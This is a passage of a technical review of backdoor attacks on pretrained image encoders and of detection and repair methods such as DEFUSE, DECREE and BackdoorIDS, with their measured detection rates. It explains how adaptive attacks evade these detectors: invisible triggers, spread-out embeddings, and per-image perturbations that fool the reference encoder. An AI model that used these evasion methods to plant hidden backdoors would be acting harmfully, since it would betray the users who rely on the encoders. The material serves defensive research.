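Chen and colleagues' measurements are more convincing. Across 150,000 pictures, simple statistics such as texture, brightness and contrast explained about 50% of the variation in pixel error, so a busy street scene tends to get a high error whether or not it contains a trigger. The same kind of statistics explained less than 7% of the variation when the researchers compared the pictures through the encoder DINOv2 instead.

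### Generating a picture and comparing its meaning

DEFUSE replaces the decoder with Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it in steps, normally guided by a text prompt. A small added layer *W* turns the suspect encoder's embedding into four vectors that take the place of the prompt. Chen and colleagues train this layer, and some of the weights through which the prompt guides the generator, by minimising

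$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,\, t,\, f(x)W\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

where *x*ₜ is a picture with random noise ϵ added, *t* is the noise level and ϵ_θ is the generator's estimate of the noise. The generator can already produce natural pictures, so it mainly has to learn what each embedding stands for.

To screen a picture *x*, DEFUSE generates a new picture *x̂* from the embedding *f*(*x*) and calculates

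$$s(x) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(\hat{x})}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(\hat{x})\rVert}$$

φ is a reference encoder, normally DINOv2, and *s* is the cosine similarity between its embeddings of the original and generated pictures. Two cats in different poses might score 0.7, and a cat and a banana 0.05 (invented figures). DEFUSE flags a picture if its score is below a threshold, 0.1 by default. The best threshold varies between datasets, but the average similarity of the generated pictures gives a rough estimate of it.

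A common measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With pixel distance, AUROC was 0.74 for the poisoned captions, 0.69 for BadEncoder and 0.61 for CTRL. With DINOv2 similarity, it was 1.00, 0.93 and 0.90.

The next table shows DEFUSE's recall and precision, along with each attack's success rate when nobody screens the images.

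| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 51.2% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| CTRL | 63.6% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| BLTO | 87.2% | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| Poisoned captions | 95.2% | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| BadEncoder | 84.1% | 93.4% | 84.3% |
| DRUPE | 99.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% |
| BadCLIP | 88.9% | 92.2% | 83.2% |

DEFUSE's recall on SSL-Backdoor is well above the attack's success rate, so it must also catch many triggered images that are not misclassified as the target class. The trigger apparently disturbs their embeddings enough for the generated picture to look wrong. DEFUSE also outperformed the four older defences it was compared with, including DeDe.

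As with DeDe, precision would be much lower if triggers were rare. Half of the test images seem to have contained the trigger, since detectors no better than guessing had a precision of about 50%. If only one image in 100 contained SSL-Backdoor's trigger, about one in 24 flagged images would contain it.

Chen and colleagues tested rare triggers directly by using DEFUSE to filter training data. They poisoned 1% of the images and let the filter remove at most 10%. DEFUSE caught 92.6% of the images with poisoned captions, and the backdoor disappeared after retraining. It caught only 43.8% of SSL-Backdoor's images and 39.4% of BadEncoder's, and those attacks still succeeded 49.1% and 87.9% of the time. SSL-Backdoor's poisoned images show the target class, so there may be little mismatch to find, but this doesn't explain the result for BadEncoder. With the extra classifier that had helped PatchSearch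 in the same test, DEFUSE caught at least 99.8% of the poisoned images from each of the four attacks.

### Cleaning a triggered picture

An operator might prefer to clean a suspicious image rather than reject it. DEFUSE does this by adding a moderate amount of noise to the image, 30% of the way along the generator's noise schedule, and then using the generator to remove the noise. The encoder receives the resulting image instead of the original.

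For the poisoned captions, this reduced the attack success rate from 95.2% to 8.0%, but raised accuracy from zero to only 22.0%. For BadCLIP, attack success fell from 88.9% to zero and accuracy rose from zero to 28.4%. These accuracy figures are presumably for triggered images, since they started at zero. The same encoders classified 62.9% and 60.1% of clean images correctly, respectively.

The cleaning therefore stops the attacker from getting the chosen label, but most of the images still get a wrong label. The embedding that guides the generator comes from the backdoored encoder, so it may steer the new picture away from what the original showed. For many uses, holding a flagged image for a person to check would be safer than classifying the cleaned version.

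### Agreement with independently trained encoders

In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues compare the suspect embedding with embeddings from trusted encoders, without generating a picture. The name refers to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models trained independently come to represent the world in similar ways. Eight models with different architectures and training methods produced largely consistent similarities between pictures, while untrained versions of the same networks showed hardly any consistency. If such consistency is normal, a picture may carry a trigger when its embedding from the suspect encoder is inconsistent with the others.

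Two encoders' embeddings can have different lengths, and the same position in each can stand for different things, so cosine similarity can't compare them directly. Chen and colleagues train a transformer to convert the suspect embedding and *K* reference embeddings into comparable vectors, *h*ₛ and *h*₁ to *h*_K. They then calculate an energy *E*, which is low when the encoders agree:

$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

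Training also sets the numbers α and β. The main experiments use two references, DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2.

The training needs no triggered images. A matched example consists of all the encoders' embeddings of one clean picture. A mismatched example combines embeddings of different pictures, such as the suspect encoder's embedding of a banana and the references' embeddings of a cat. This imitates what a backdoor does. With *M* mismatched examples for each matched one, the loss is

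$$-\log \sigma(-E) - \sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\big(1-\sigma(-E_m)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If α is 10 and β is −1.39, a matched example with an average cosine of 0.8 has −*E* = 6.61 and a loss of about 0.001. A mismatched example with a cosine of 0.1 has −*E* = −0.39 and a loss of 0.52, so training mostly pushes the mismatched vectors further apart.

### What the mutual-information bound covers

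Chen and colleagues prove that mismatched examples have a higher average energy than matched ones. The proof starts with an ideal energy, *E*\* = −log *p*(*z*ₛ | *z*ᵣ), which is high when the suspect embedding *z*ₛ is improbable given the reference embeddings *z*ᵣ. For matched examples, its average is the uncertainty about *z*ₛ that remains once *z*ᵣ is known. For mismatched examples, the average is the full uncertainty about *z*ₛ plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. Subtracting one average from the other gives

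$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*] = I(Z_s; Z_r) + \mathbb{E}_{z_r}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_s)\,\|\,p(z_s \mid z_r)\big)\big] \ \ge\ I(Z_s; Z_r)$$

The gap is therefore at least the mutual information between the suspect and reference embeddings. Suppose each encoder only distinguishes animals from vehicles, the two are equally common, and the encoders agree on 90% of pictures. The average energy is 0.47 bits for matched examples and 1.74 bits for mismatched ones. The gap of 1.27 bits is the sum of 0.53 bits of mutual information and 0.74 bits of divergence.

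A detector can misjudge single images even when the average energies differ. To bound its error rates, Chen and colleagues also assume that energies far from the average are rare, at least as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation κ. If the gap between the averages is γ and the threshold is halfway between them, each of the two error rates is at most exp(−γ²/8κ²). This is 1.1% if the gap is six times κ, but 61% if it is twice κ, so the bound is useful only when the gap is large relative to κ.

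The bound also requires the trained energy to be close to the ideal one and all terms to be finite. Its main limitation is that it covers randomly mismatched embeddings, whereas an attacker chooses the target. A trigger that makes a husky look like a malamute causes a much smaller disagreement than randomly pairing a husky with a banana. The proof therefore explains why the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will detect any particular attack.

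Across seven backdoor attacks on an ImageNet encoder, the average AUROC was 0.94, with a low of 0.84. For the two attacks on CLIP, it was about 0.95.

### Correcting the embedding

*The Platonic Defense* can also correct a suspect embedding. To do this, Chen and colleagues train a second network to remove noise added to clean embeddings, using the reference embeddings as a guide. If *z̃* is an embedding with noise of size σ and *D* is the network's estimate of the clean version, then (*D* − *z̃*)/σ² is the direction in which the embedding becomes more probable. For example, if one number in the embedding is 1.4, its estimated clean value is 1.0 and σ is 0.5, the direction for that number is −1.6, so it should fall. Repeatedly adjusting the embedding in this way makes it consistent with the references.

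Across the seven attacks, the correction reduced the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, to 77.47%. For the two attacks on CLIP, attack success fell to zero and accuracy on triggered images averaged 54.80%. These accuracies are far higher than with DEFUSE's cleaning. The correction is also likely to require less computation, because the network works on embeddings instead of whole images.

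### Why not use the trusted encoder instead?

DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense both require a trusted encoder, so a defender could simply use that encoder and discard the suspect one.

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments supports this objection for correction. They used four reference encoders and let the attacker corrupt some. With no corrupted references, accuracy was 62.5% on both clean and triggered images. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone cut it to about 32%, and corrupting SigLIP2 and DINOv2 together cut it to about 4%. In every combination, accuracy on clean and triggered images differed by less than one percentage point. The corrected embedding therefore seems to come almost entirely from the references, with the suspect encoder contributing little except the format that the existing classifier expects.

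A reference encoder can be good enough to check another encoder without being good enough to replace it. A hospital may have an encoder trained on its own scans that works better on them than any public one. To check it, the reference only has to detect when an embedding represents something quite different from the picture. DEFUSE gives some evidence that a general encoder can do this. With DINOv2 and a generator adapted on ordinary ImageNet pictures, it caught 97% of triggered images of skin lesions and flagged 8% of the clean ones. For chest X-rays, the figures were 87% and 17%. However, a trigger that makes a malignant mole look benign may cause too small a change for a general encoder to detect.

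Replacing an encoder can also be expensive. A company with a search index of a billion pictures would have to embed them all again and retrain every classifier, whereas it can add a screen to the existing system. Comparing encoders also reduces how much the company has to trust each one. If DINOv2 had its own backdoor with a different trigger, that trigger would also make the encoders disagree, so the comparison could reveal it.

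These replies support screening more strongly than correction. A developer starting a new project with ordinary photographs has little reason to keep a suspect encoder when a trusted one is available.

### Covering the picture piece by piece

Huang and colleagues avoid the objection with BackdoorIDS, which needs only the suspect encoder and the image. They argue that an active trigger dominates the embedding so much that the rest of the image hardly affects it. Gradually covering a cat picture that contains a trigger should therefore change the embedding little until the trigger stops working. The embedding should then jump to one that fits the visible parts of the cat. With a clean picture, the embedding should change gradually as more of the picture is covered.

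BackdoorIDS divides the picture into 256 patches and covers them one at a time in random order. It stops after three quarters of them, because even clean embeddings shift sharply when very little of the picture is left. The encoder embeds all 193 versions, including the original. BackdoorIDS calculates the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a chosen factor to get a radius. The DBSCAN clustering method then groups embeddings that lie within this radius of each other, directly or through a chain of neighbours. BackdoorIDS classifies the picture as clean if there is one cluster and as carrying a trigger if there are more.

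Suppose the factor is 5. In a clean picture, the first five embeddings might be 0.010 apart on average, which gives a radius of 0.050. If each later step moves the embedding by 0.01 to 0.03, all the versions form one cluster. In a triggered picture, the first five might be only 0.001 apart, so the radius is 0.005. A jump of 0.6 when the trigger fails then splits the sequence. (All these distances are invented.)

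Huang and colleagues report that BackdoorIDS outperforms earlier detectors on several kinds of encoder, including the one in LLaVA-1.5, and that it tolerates noise and image compression. The operator still has to choose the factor, and setting it too low causes false alarms while setting it too high misses attacks. The right value depends on the encoder, because the first few embeddings of a clean picture lie closer together in large encoders such as CLIP.

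The premise suits tampered encoders best, because tampering erases most of the differences between triggered pictures. With a poisoning attack such as CTRL, the picture's own content may still contribute to the embedding, so the early versions would differ more and the jump would be smaller. The test could also miss a very small trigger, because one that fits inside a single patch stays uncovered in a quarter of the random orders. The operator could repeat the test with another order, but each test requires 193 runs of the encoder. The test is also likely to flag clean pictures of a small object on a plain background, such as a bird in the sky, because covering the object changes the embedding abruptly.

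*TrojanDec* (2025), a "data-free" method according to its title, detects triggered images and tries to restore them. In a test on an encoder backdoored by CorruptEncoder, it missed 1.33% of the triggered images and flagged 3.78% of the clean ones. CorruptEncoder is a useful test because PatchSearch had missed many of its poisoned training images. Restoring the images lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 3%, but that rate doesn't measure how many restored images were classified correctly.

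## Attacks built to hide the signs that defences look for

In an adaptive attack, the designer knows or guesses how a defence works and changes the attack to evade it while keeping the backdoor effective. Most defences for encoders look for a side effect of the backdoor, such as a small patch or a tight group of embeddings. Early attackers had no reason to avoid these side effects, so a high detection rate on early attacks only shows that the side effects appear when nobody tries to remove them.

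Zhang and colleagues tested Beatrix, one of the older filters compared with ASSET, on two backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders, using 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures for each. It caught 499 of the triggered pictures when the backdoor came from BadEncoder, but none when it came from their own invisible-trigger attack, presented at CVPR in 2025. Beatrix also flagged 24 clean pictures in both tests, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the drop.

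A defence can also miss an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, as DECREE missed CTRL. It also matters who runs the test, because designers of a defence may stop looking for an attack that beats it once their first adaptive attack fails, and designers of an attack have little reason to adjust the defences they test it on.

### Triggers without a visible patch

A trigger can be a faint change across the whole picture and still move the picture's embedding to the target. Such a trigger leaves no small area that a defender could find, cut out or cover. PatchSearch and PoisonCAM both need such an area. DECREE instead needs a small fixed pattern that has the same effect as the trigger.

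Zhang and colleagues ran DECREE on six encoders backdoored with their invisible trigger, which varies from picture to picture. The smallest patterns it found had normalised sizes of 0.15 to 0.39, all above the threshold of 0.1, so DECREE flagged none of the encoders. These results include no clean encoders, so they don't show whether a threshold fitted to each architecture would have worked better.

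The trigger also makes inspection harder. Grad-CAM heatmaps looked similar for clean and triggered pictures. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, triggered pictures scored 0.96 against their originals, compared with 0.84 for BadEncoder's white square. A person looking through the 20 most suspicious images would probably see nothing odd. The attack also succeeded almost every time under simulated sensor noise, so ordinary noise is not a reliable remedy.

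Neural Cleanse also missed the invisible trigger, with scores between 0.88 and 1.61. This is weak evidence that the invisible trigger is harder to detect, because Neural Cleanse had already missed classifiers built on encoders backdoored with BadEncoder's visible patch.

An attacker who keeps the patch can weaken DeDe's detection by making it smaller. DeDe's decoder receives a few pieces of the original picture, and a small trigger leaves more of that picture intact. On traffic-sign images 32 pixels wide, Chen and colleagues found that a trigger 4 pixels wide still succeeded 96% of the time. The decoder rebuilt those pictures so well that the area under DeDe's detection curve fell to 0.82.

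Noisy Alignment (2025) uses an ordinary visible patch, yet it succeeded more than 60% of the time after PatchSearch filtered the data. The experiments described so far include no successful defence against it. Several of its designers later worked on DEFUSE, but it is not among the seven attacks in DEFUSE's main tests.

DEFUSE stayed effective when Chen and colleagues replaced BadEncoder's patch with other kinds of trigger, including one blended into the whole image.

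### Spreading out the dense region

An attacker who tampers with an encoder's weights can try to make it embed triggered images close to the target but spread apart from each other. This spread weakens defences that rely on near-identical embeddings, such as DECREE and the trigger generators in SSLDefender.

Feng and colleagues tested this against DECREE in 2023. They trained encoders with BadEncoder while also pushing the embeddings of triggered pictures apart at different strengths. Each row below is an average over ten encoders.

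| Pressure to spread out | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Normalised size found | DECREE's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 | backdoored |
| Low | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 | backdoored |
| Medium | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 | clean |
| High | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 | clean |

The main text describes the same result as a fall from 99.9% to 69.9%. The target is a digit one in the main text and a truck in the appendix. The truck is more likely, because the paper measures success on STL-10, which has no digits.

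Evading detection may reduce the attack success rate by less than 30 points. At medium pressure, the normalised size was already well above the threshold. Linear interpolation between the low and medium rows gives an attack success rate of about 87% at a size of 0.1, though this is only a rough guide because nobody measured that point. The encoder would also lose about three points of clean accuracy, which a user with no clean version to compare it with is unlikely to notice.

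### Does hiding have to weaken the backdoor?

Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly evade DECREE while keeping a high success rate. They reason that the embeddings of triggered pictures must all be similar to the target's, and therefore to each other.

The geometry supports a weaker version of this. Let *v*₁ to *v*_N be the embeddings of triggered pictures, scaled to length 1, and let *u* be the target's. If *c* is the average cosine similarity between the triggered embeddings and *u*, then

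$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} v_p^\top v_q \;=\; \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} v_p \Big\rVert^2 \;\ge\; c^2$$

The left side is the average that DECREE requires to exceed 0.99. The inequality holds because a vector is at least as long as its component in any direction, here the direction of *u*. The average similarity between triggered pictures must be at least 0.98 if *c* is 0.99, but it can be as low as 0.72, far below DECREE's threshold, if *c* is 0.85.

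Whether a similarity of 0.85 is close enough to the target depends on the classifier. In the earlier example with trucks, birds and ships, any embedding with a similarity of 0.85 to the truck's gets the label "truck". A classifier that separates 100 dog breeds has boundaries much closer to each breed, so an attacker would have less room to spread the embeddings. How much hiding weakens the attack therefore depends partly on the task, and the experiment above measured this on only ten quite different classes.

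The argument also assumes that a small fixed pattern can move any picture to the dense region. The invisible-trigger attack violates this assumption. It still moves triggered pictures towards a reference picture, much as BadEncoder does, so a dense region may well remain. But the attack evaded DECREE, apparently because DECREE couldn't find a small pattern that moves pictures there. The attack's success rate stayed at about 99%, and Zhang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 73.10%, compared with 72.96% for untouched encoders.

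The evidence that hiding a backdoor involves a trade-off comes only from ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The evidence against this is broader but uneven. The invisible trigger worked with six training methods and succeeded 98.66% of the time on an ImageNet encoder and 99.95% on CLIP, but it was shown to evade DECREE only on encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Liu and Zhang's BadVision also evaded DECREE, on the image encoders of two vision-language models.

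All of these counterexamples come from the attacks' own designers and involve tampering with the weights, but they are enough to refute a general claim that evading DECREE must weaken a backdoor. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less control over the embeddings, and may find it harder to evade DECREE without weakening the backdoor.

### Triggered images that resemble clean ones

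Other defences look for statistical differences between triggered and clean images. An attacker can remove this sign by giving triggered images embeddings that are spread in roughly the same way as those of clean images, or that mix with those of the target class. This makes triggered images harder to detect for outlier detectors and filters such as Beatrix and ASSET.

DRUPE (2024), which tampers with the weights, takes the first approach. BLTO (2024), which poisons the training data, takes the second.

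Chen and colleagues did not design either attack, so their comparison is more independent. It also includes DBCL, a detector that looks for embeddings with an unusual local density. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Detector | BadEncoder | DRUPE | BLTO |
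|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| DBCL | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| DeDe | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| DEFUSE | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

DBCL and DeDe did no better than chance at detecting BLTO's triggered images, which fits the idea that these images blend in with clean ones. DEFUSE detected them about as well as it detected BadEncoder's. It is one of the few countermeasures that worked against BLTO, since distillation left most of the backdoor in place.

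Unexpectedly, DBCL and DeDe both detected DRUPE better than they detected BadEncoder, which isn't designed to evade detection. This may be because DRUPE was the stronger backdoor in this comparison, so more of its triggered pictures had clearly wrong embeddings. Only DEFUSE did clearly worse against DRUPE than against BadEncoder. Matching the overall distribution evidently doesn't make each picture's embedding look normal. Distillation also weakened DRUPE, though much less in some tests than in others.

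The DECREE row can't show whether DRUPE evades DECREE, because DECREE was designed to scan encoders rather than classify single images. It also did no better in this test on plain BadEncoder.

The invisible trigger also seems to leave little statistical trace. Besides the CIFAR-10 result, Zhang and colleagues found that Beatrix caught 5 of 500 triggered pictures for an STL-10 encoder, compared with 458 when the attack was BadEncoder. Beatrix's scores for clean pictures and pictures with the invisible trigger largely overlapped.

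Their test of ASSET is much weaker evidence. ASSET found 7.14% of the poisoned images and flagged 1.8% of the clean ones, but they had put the trigger on every image in CIFAR-10. ASSET assumes that less than half of the dataset is poisoned, so it should fail here with almost any trigger. The test also fits the attack poorly, because someone who tampers with a finished encoder doesn't need to add images to anyone's training set.

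### Suppressing the target class's own features

Ordinary features can also hide a backdoor from a scan. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse compute a score for each class and look for an outlier. A class with very distinctive features can get an extreme score without any backdoor, so the backdoor's real target class no longer stands out.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, propose a remedy for classifiers (CSO) that discourages the search from using a class's ordinary features while scanning that class. Without those features, little can raise an ordinary class's score, but the trigger can still raise the target class's score.

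They motivate this with a linear classifier that gives a feature vector *y* the score *w*ₖ·*y* for class *k*. For an ordinary class, they assume that the weights *w*ₖ are a sum of the class's clean training examples, each multiplied by a non-negative number. For the target class, the sum also includes α*b*, where *b* is a triggered example and α is positive. If the scanner tries only unit vectors orthogonal to all the clean examples of the class, the highest possible score is 0 for an ordinary class. For the target class, it is the length of the component of α*b* orthogonal to the clean examples.

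Suppose there are three features and the third responds only to the trigger. A distinctive ordinary class has weights (5, 0, 0), and the target class has weights (0, 3, 2). Without the restriction, the highest scores are 5 for the ordinary class and √13 ≈ 3.6 for the target, so the ordinary class looks more suspicious. With the restriction, the scores are 0 and 2, so the target stands out.

Deep networks don't separate features this neatly, so CSO uses a penalty instead of a strict rule. One scanner it can improve is MM-BD, which searches for an input *z* that gives class *t* the largest possible lead over every other class. With CSO, the scanner minimises

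$$-\Big[g_t(z) - \max_{k \neq t} g_k(z)\Big] + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

Here *g*ₜ is the classifier's score for class *t*, and *C*ₜ measures how similar the features of *z* are to the ordinary features of that class. The weight λ balances the two terms. The scanner needs a few clean, labelled images of each class (ten in the main experiments) to estimate those ordinary features.

Yang and colleagues tested the change on CIFAR-10 classifiers with backdoors designed to work on images from one source class. They also made precise versions, in which the trigger rarely affects images from other classes. The table shows the share of scans that detected the backdoor and identified the right target.

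| Trigger | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO | MM-BD, precise version | MM-BD with CSO, precise version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 66% | 96% | 40% | 70% |
| Single pixel | 68% | 100% | 20% | 94% |
| Faint chessboard | 32% | 78% | 0% | 66% |
| Blended patch | 52% | 84% | 12% | 78% |

CSO also reduced false alarms, from 14% of scans of clean models to 4%. It helped less with harder triggers. Detection rose from 0% to 20% for a trigger that slightly warps the picture, and from 10% to 48% for one that changes with each input. Each figure comes from ten models scanned five times each, so one unusual model can shift it by ten points.

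They also built an adaptive attack with dogs as the target class and a trigger made from a dog's face, so the trigger's features overlap with those that CSO suppresses. In the strongest version, triggered pictures had an average similarity of 0.64 to pictures of real dogs, compared with 0.67 among the real dog pictures themselves. CSO still detected the backdoor in 90% of scans, and in at least 96% for the weaker versions. The attack succeeded between 88% and 100% of the time, but the dog's face became easy to see.

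A developer could apply CSO to a classifier built on a suspect encoder, and Yang and colleagues include DRUPE among their thirteen attacks. But their derivation doesn't cover a backdoor inherited from the encoder. A linear probe trained on clean images has no term α*b* in its weights. The trigger works because the encoder gives triggered pictures the target class's own features, which CSO suppresses. Under the linear assumptions, the target class would therefore score 0, like every other class. CSO may still detect such backdoors in a real network if the trigger leaves other traces in the features, but the linear argument gives no reason to expect it. Entanglement makes the same problem likely for poisoned encoders.

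### Mismatch between picture and embedding

Patches, dense regions and unusual statistics are side effects that an attacker can try to avoid. DEFUSE uses a sign closer to the attack's purpose, a mismatch between an image and its embedding. A picture of a cat can pass for a banana only if its embedding doesn't fit a cat, so removing the mismatch would normally remove the attack. This better supports the claim that evading a defence makes an attack less effective, though the support is weaker when the target looks much like the original.

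An attacker can still interfere with how a defender measures the mismatch. Chen and colleagues tested DEFUSE against an attacker with full access to it. This attacker adds a faint change to each triggered picture so that the reference encoder rates the original and generated pictures as similar. DEFUSE's AUROC fell to 0.78, from close to 1.00 when they used their default CLIP encoder with poisoned captions. Adding random noise to the altered pictures raised it to 0.90.

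The recovery is encouraging, but the test leaves three gaps. The reported results don't show whether the backdoor still worked after the extra change, which may have weakened it without affecting the AUROC. The attacker also had no chance to adapt to the added noise. And an operator wouldn't know which pictures carry the extra change, so they would have to add noise to every picture, including clean ones, where it could cause false alarms. The published plot covers only 50 pictures, so both figures are probably rough.

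This attack is harder to carry out than the others because the attacker must know the generator and the reference encoder and prepare every picture separately. An ordinary trigger can be added to any picture unchanged. An operator can make the attack harder by keeping the reference encoder secret, although an attacker might guess a popular one such as DINOv2.

The attacker could instead add triggered pictures to those the defender uses to adapt the generator. The generator might then learn to turn a banana's embedding back into a picture of a cat with a trigger. Chen and colleagues added up to 30,000 triggered pictures, about 3.3% of the training set, and detection hardly changed. They suggest that the generator's existing representation of natural pictures is too strong for a small share of misleading examples to override.

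## Why published detection rates disagree

Published results for the scanner DECREE range from nearly perfect to useless. Feng and colleagues, who designed it, reported about 99% accuracy in 2023. Zheng and colleagues reported about 50% accuracy on encoders backdoored by poisoned training images. In the comparison published with DEFUSE in August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a recall of 0.1% against the BadEncoder attack, although DECREE had detected all 297 BadEncoder models in Feng and colleagues' tests.

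### Different attacks

The 50% figure refers to a different family of attacks. Most of the backdoored encoders in the 2023 test had tampered weights, while Zheng and colleagues wrote about SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, which only poison the training images. They didn't run DECREE themselves, and their figure appears in a single remark citing the 2023 paper, which says that DECREE missed both attacks.

DECREE probably caught none of these backdoors, even though its accuracy was 50%. If half of the encoders in a test are clean, a scanner that labels every encoder clean is right half the time.

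The headline figure for SSL-Cleanse, 82.2% on ImageNet-100, is also an accuracy over equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders. SSL-Cleanse caught 79.7% of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 15.3% of the clean ones. The headline figures don't show which of the two scanners is better, because their main tests have no attack in common.

### Judging images instead of encoders

DECREE gives one verdict per encoder, whereas DEFUSE gives one per image. To compare them, Chen and colleagues had to make DECREE score images, but they don't explain how. They could have measured how closely each image's embedding matches the embeddings that DECREE's recovered pattern produces. That score could fail even on an encoder that DECREE correctly flags, because a pattern can be small enough to reveal a backdoor and still imitate the real trigger badly.

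The results for individual attacks suggest that the two tests measure largely different things. In the image test, DECREE did best against poisoned captions, the only attack for which it had missed any backdoors in its main encoder test. It also caught 56.9% of CTRL's triggered images, although the encoder scan had missed CTRL.

The backdoors also differed in strength. BadEncoder succeeded 84.1% of the time in the 2026 comparison, while Feng and colleagues included only BadEncoder models that succeeded at least 99% of the time. DECREE might therefore have missed the 2026 encoder in an ordinary scan too. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because DECREE's recall was also 0.1% against DRUPE, which succeeded 99.8% of the time.

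### The other defences in the DEFUSE comparison

The table shows how three older defences did in the same test. Each cell gives recall, then precision. DEFUSE's recall ranged from 75.5% to 98.0%, and its precision from 77.0% to 92.3%.

| Attack | DECREE | DBCL | DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 0.1% / 41.2% | 51.5% / 51.5% | 71.0% / 51.6% |
| CTRL | 56.9% / 60.9% | 47.6% / 47.6% | 96.2% / 50.6% |
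| BLTO | 70.4% / 66.7% | 50.8% / 50.8% | 51.4% / 52.0% |
| Poisoned captions | 76.7% / 97.4% | 91.7% / 91.7% | 85.3% / 55.4% |
| BadEncoder | 0.1% / 42.8% | 59.7% / 59.7% | 69.2% / 61.0% |
| DRUPE | 0.1% / 40.0% | 73.2% / 73.2% | 38.1% / 74.1% |
| BadCLIP | 68.1% / 74.5% | 66.0% / 66.0% | 79.7% / 51.6% |

Chen and colleagues both designed DEFUSE and ran this comparison, so they had more reason to tune their own method carefully than to find the best settings for the competing methods.

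The table doesn't give the share of test images that carried a trigger, but detectors no better than chance had a precision of about 50%, which implies an even split. DeDe's 96.2% recall against CTRL therefore shows almost no ability to tell triggered images from clean ones, because its 50.6% precision means it also flagged about 94% of the clean images.

DeDe did much better in its original tests, catching 93.1% of triggered images for BadEncoder and 97.6% for DRUPE. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to image size. The original tests used images 64 pixels wide, and theirs used images 224 pixels wide, so DeDe's decoder had to rebuild about 12 times as many pixels. This explanation is plausible, but the encoders and datasets also changed, and the comparison didn't isolate the effect of size by running DeDe at both sizes against the same attack.

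### The density-based detector

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) introduced DBCL for CLIP. DBCL compares each image's embedding with a random sample of other image and text embeddings, and gives a high score to an image that stands out from its neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues conclude that DBCL works only against poisoned captions, which is mostly right, but their table also shows partial success against DRUPE.

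DBCL's recall equals its precision in every row. The two are equal only if the detector flags exactly as many images as carry the trigger, so DBCL's threshold seems to depend on the share of triggered images, as does the threshold in DeDe's own tests.

An even split could also put an outlier detector at a disadvantage, since triggered images hardly stand out when half of the images around them carry the same trigger. Chen and colleagues' test avoids this problem because only 1% of the training data was poisoned. Each filter could remove up to 10% of the images, so random removal would catch at most about 10% of the poisoned ones. DBCL caught 93.8% of the images with poisoned captions, slightly more than DEFUSE's 92.6%. But DBCL caught only 8.5% of the poisoned images for SSL-Backdoor, 13.6% for BadEncoder and 19.5% for BadCLIP.

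In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues retested DBCL under the name DetectCLIP. Its AUROC was 1.00 for two attacks on CLIP but averaged 0.31 for seven attacks on an encoder trained only on images. A value below 0.5 means triggered images tended to look less suspicious than clean ones. For three of the seven attacks it was below 0.15, so reversing the score would have separated the images well. This would make sense if those triggered images formed a dense group in which none stood out. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to reverse the score.

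The two papers also report different results for BadCLIP, even though they have the same first author. DBCL separated BadCLIP's triggered images from clean ones perfectly in *The Platonic Defense*, but it caught only 66.0% of them in the DEFUSE comparison. The two tests used slightly different versions of CLIP and different samples of training data.

### A missing step in PatchSearch

In Chen and colleagues' test with 1% poison, PatchSearch had a recall of 23.1% against SSL-Backdoor, compared with about 98% in Tejankar and colleagues' tests. The difference probably comes mostly from leaving out the final classifier, which is part of the original method but which Chen and colleagues treat as an optional "classifier trick". Adding it raised recall to 98.3%.

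The classifier raised PatchSearch's recall to 99.9% for BadEncoder, but only to 26.9% for poisoned captions and 17.8% for BadCLIP. With the classifier, PatchSearch also needs images known to be clean, which the original method doesn't.

### What an encoder alarm means when backdoors are rare

Even an accurate scanner gives mostly false alarms if almost everything it scans is clean. In the 2023 test, DECREE caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders (99.1%) and flagged 2 of 111 clean ones (1.8%). If someone used it to scan 100,000 published encoders, and one in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would flag about 99 of the 100 backdoored encoders and about 1,800 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 5% of the flagged encoders would have a backdoor, compared with 0.1% of all those scanned.

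The 5% share of correct alarms is uncertain because it depends on only two false alarms. The true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2%, which would make 31% of alarms correct, to 6.4%, which would make 1.5% correct. Both false alarms came from the 30 clean ResNet-18 encoders, so someone who scans mainly small networks should expect the share of correct alarms to be near the low end.

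With SSL-Cleanse's error rates on ImageNet-100, only about one alarm in 190 would be right, though those rates come from attacks that DECREE missed.

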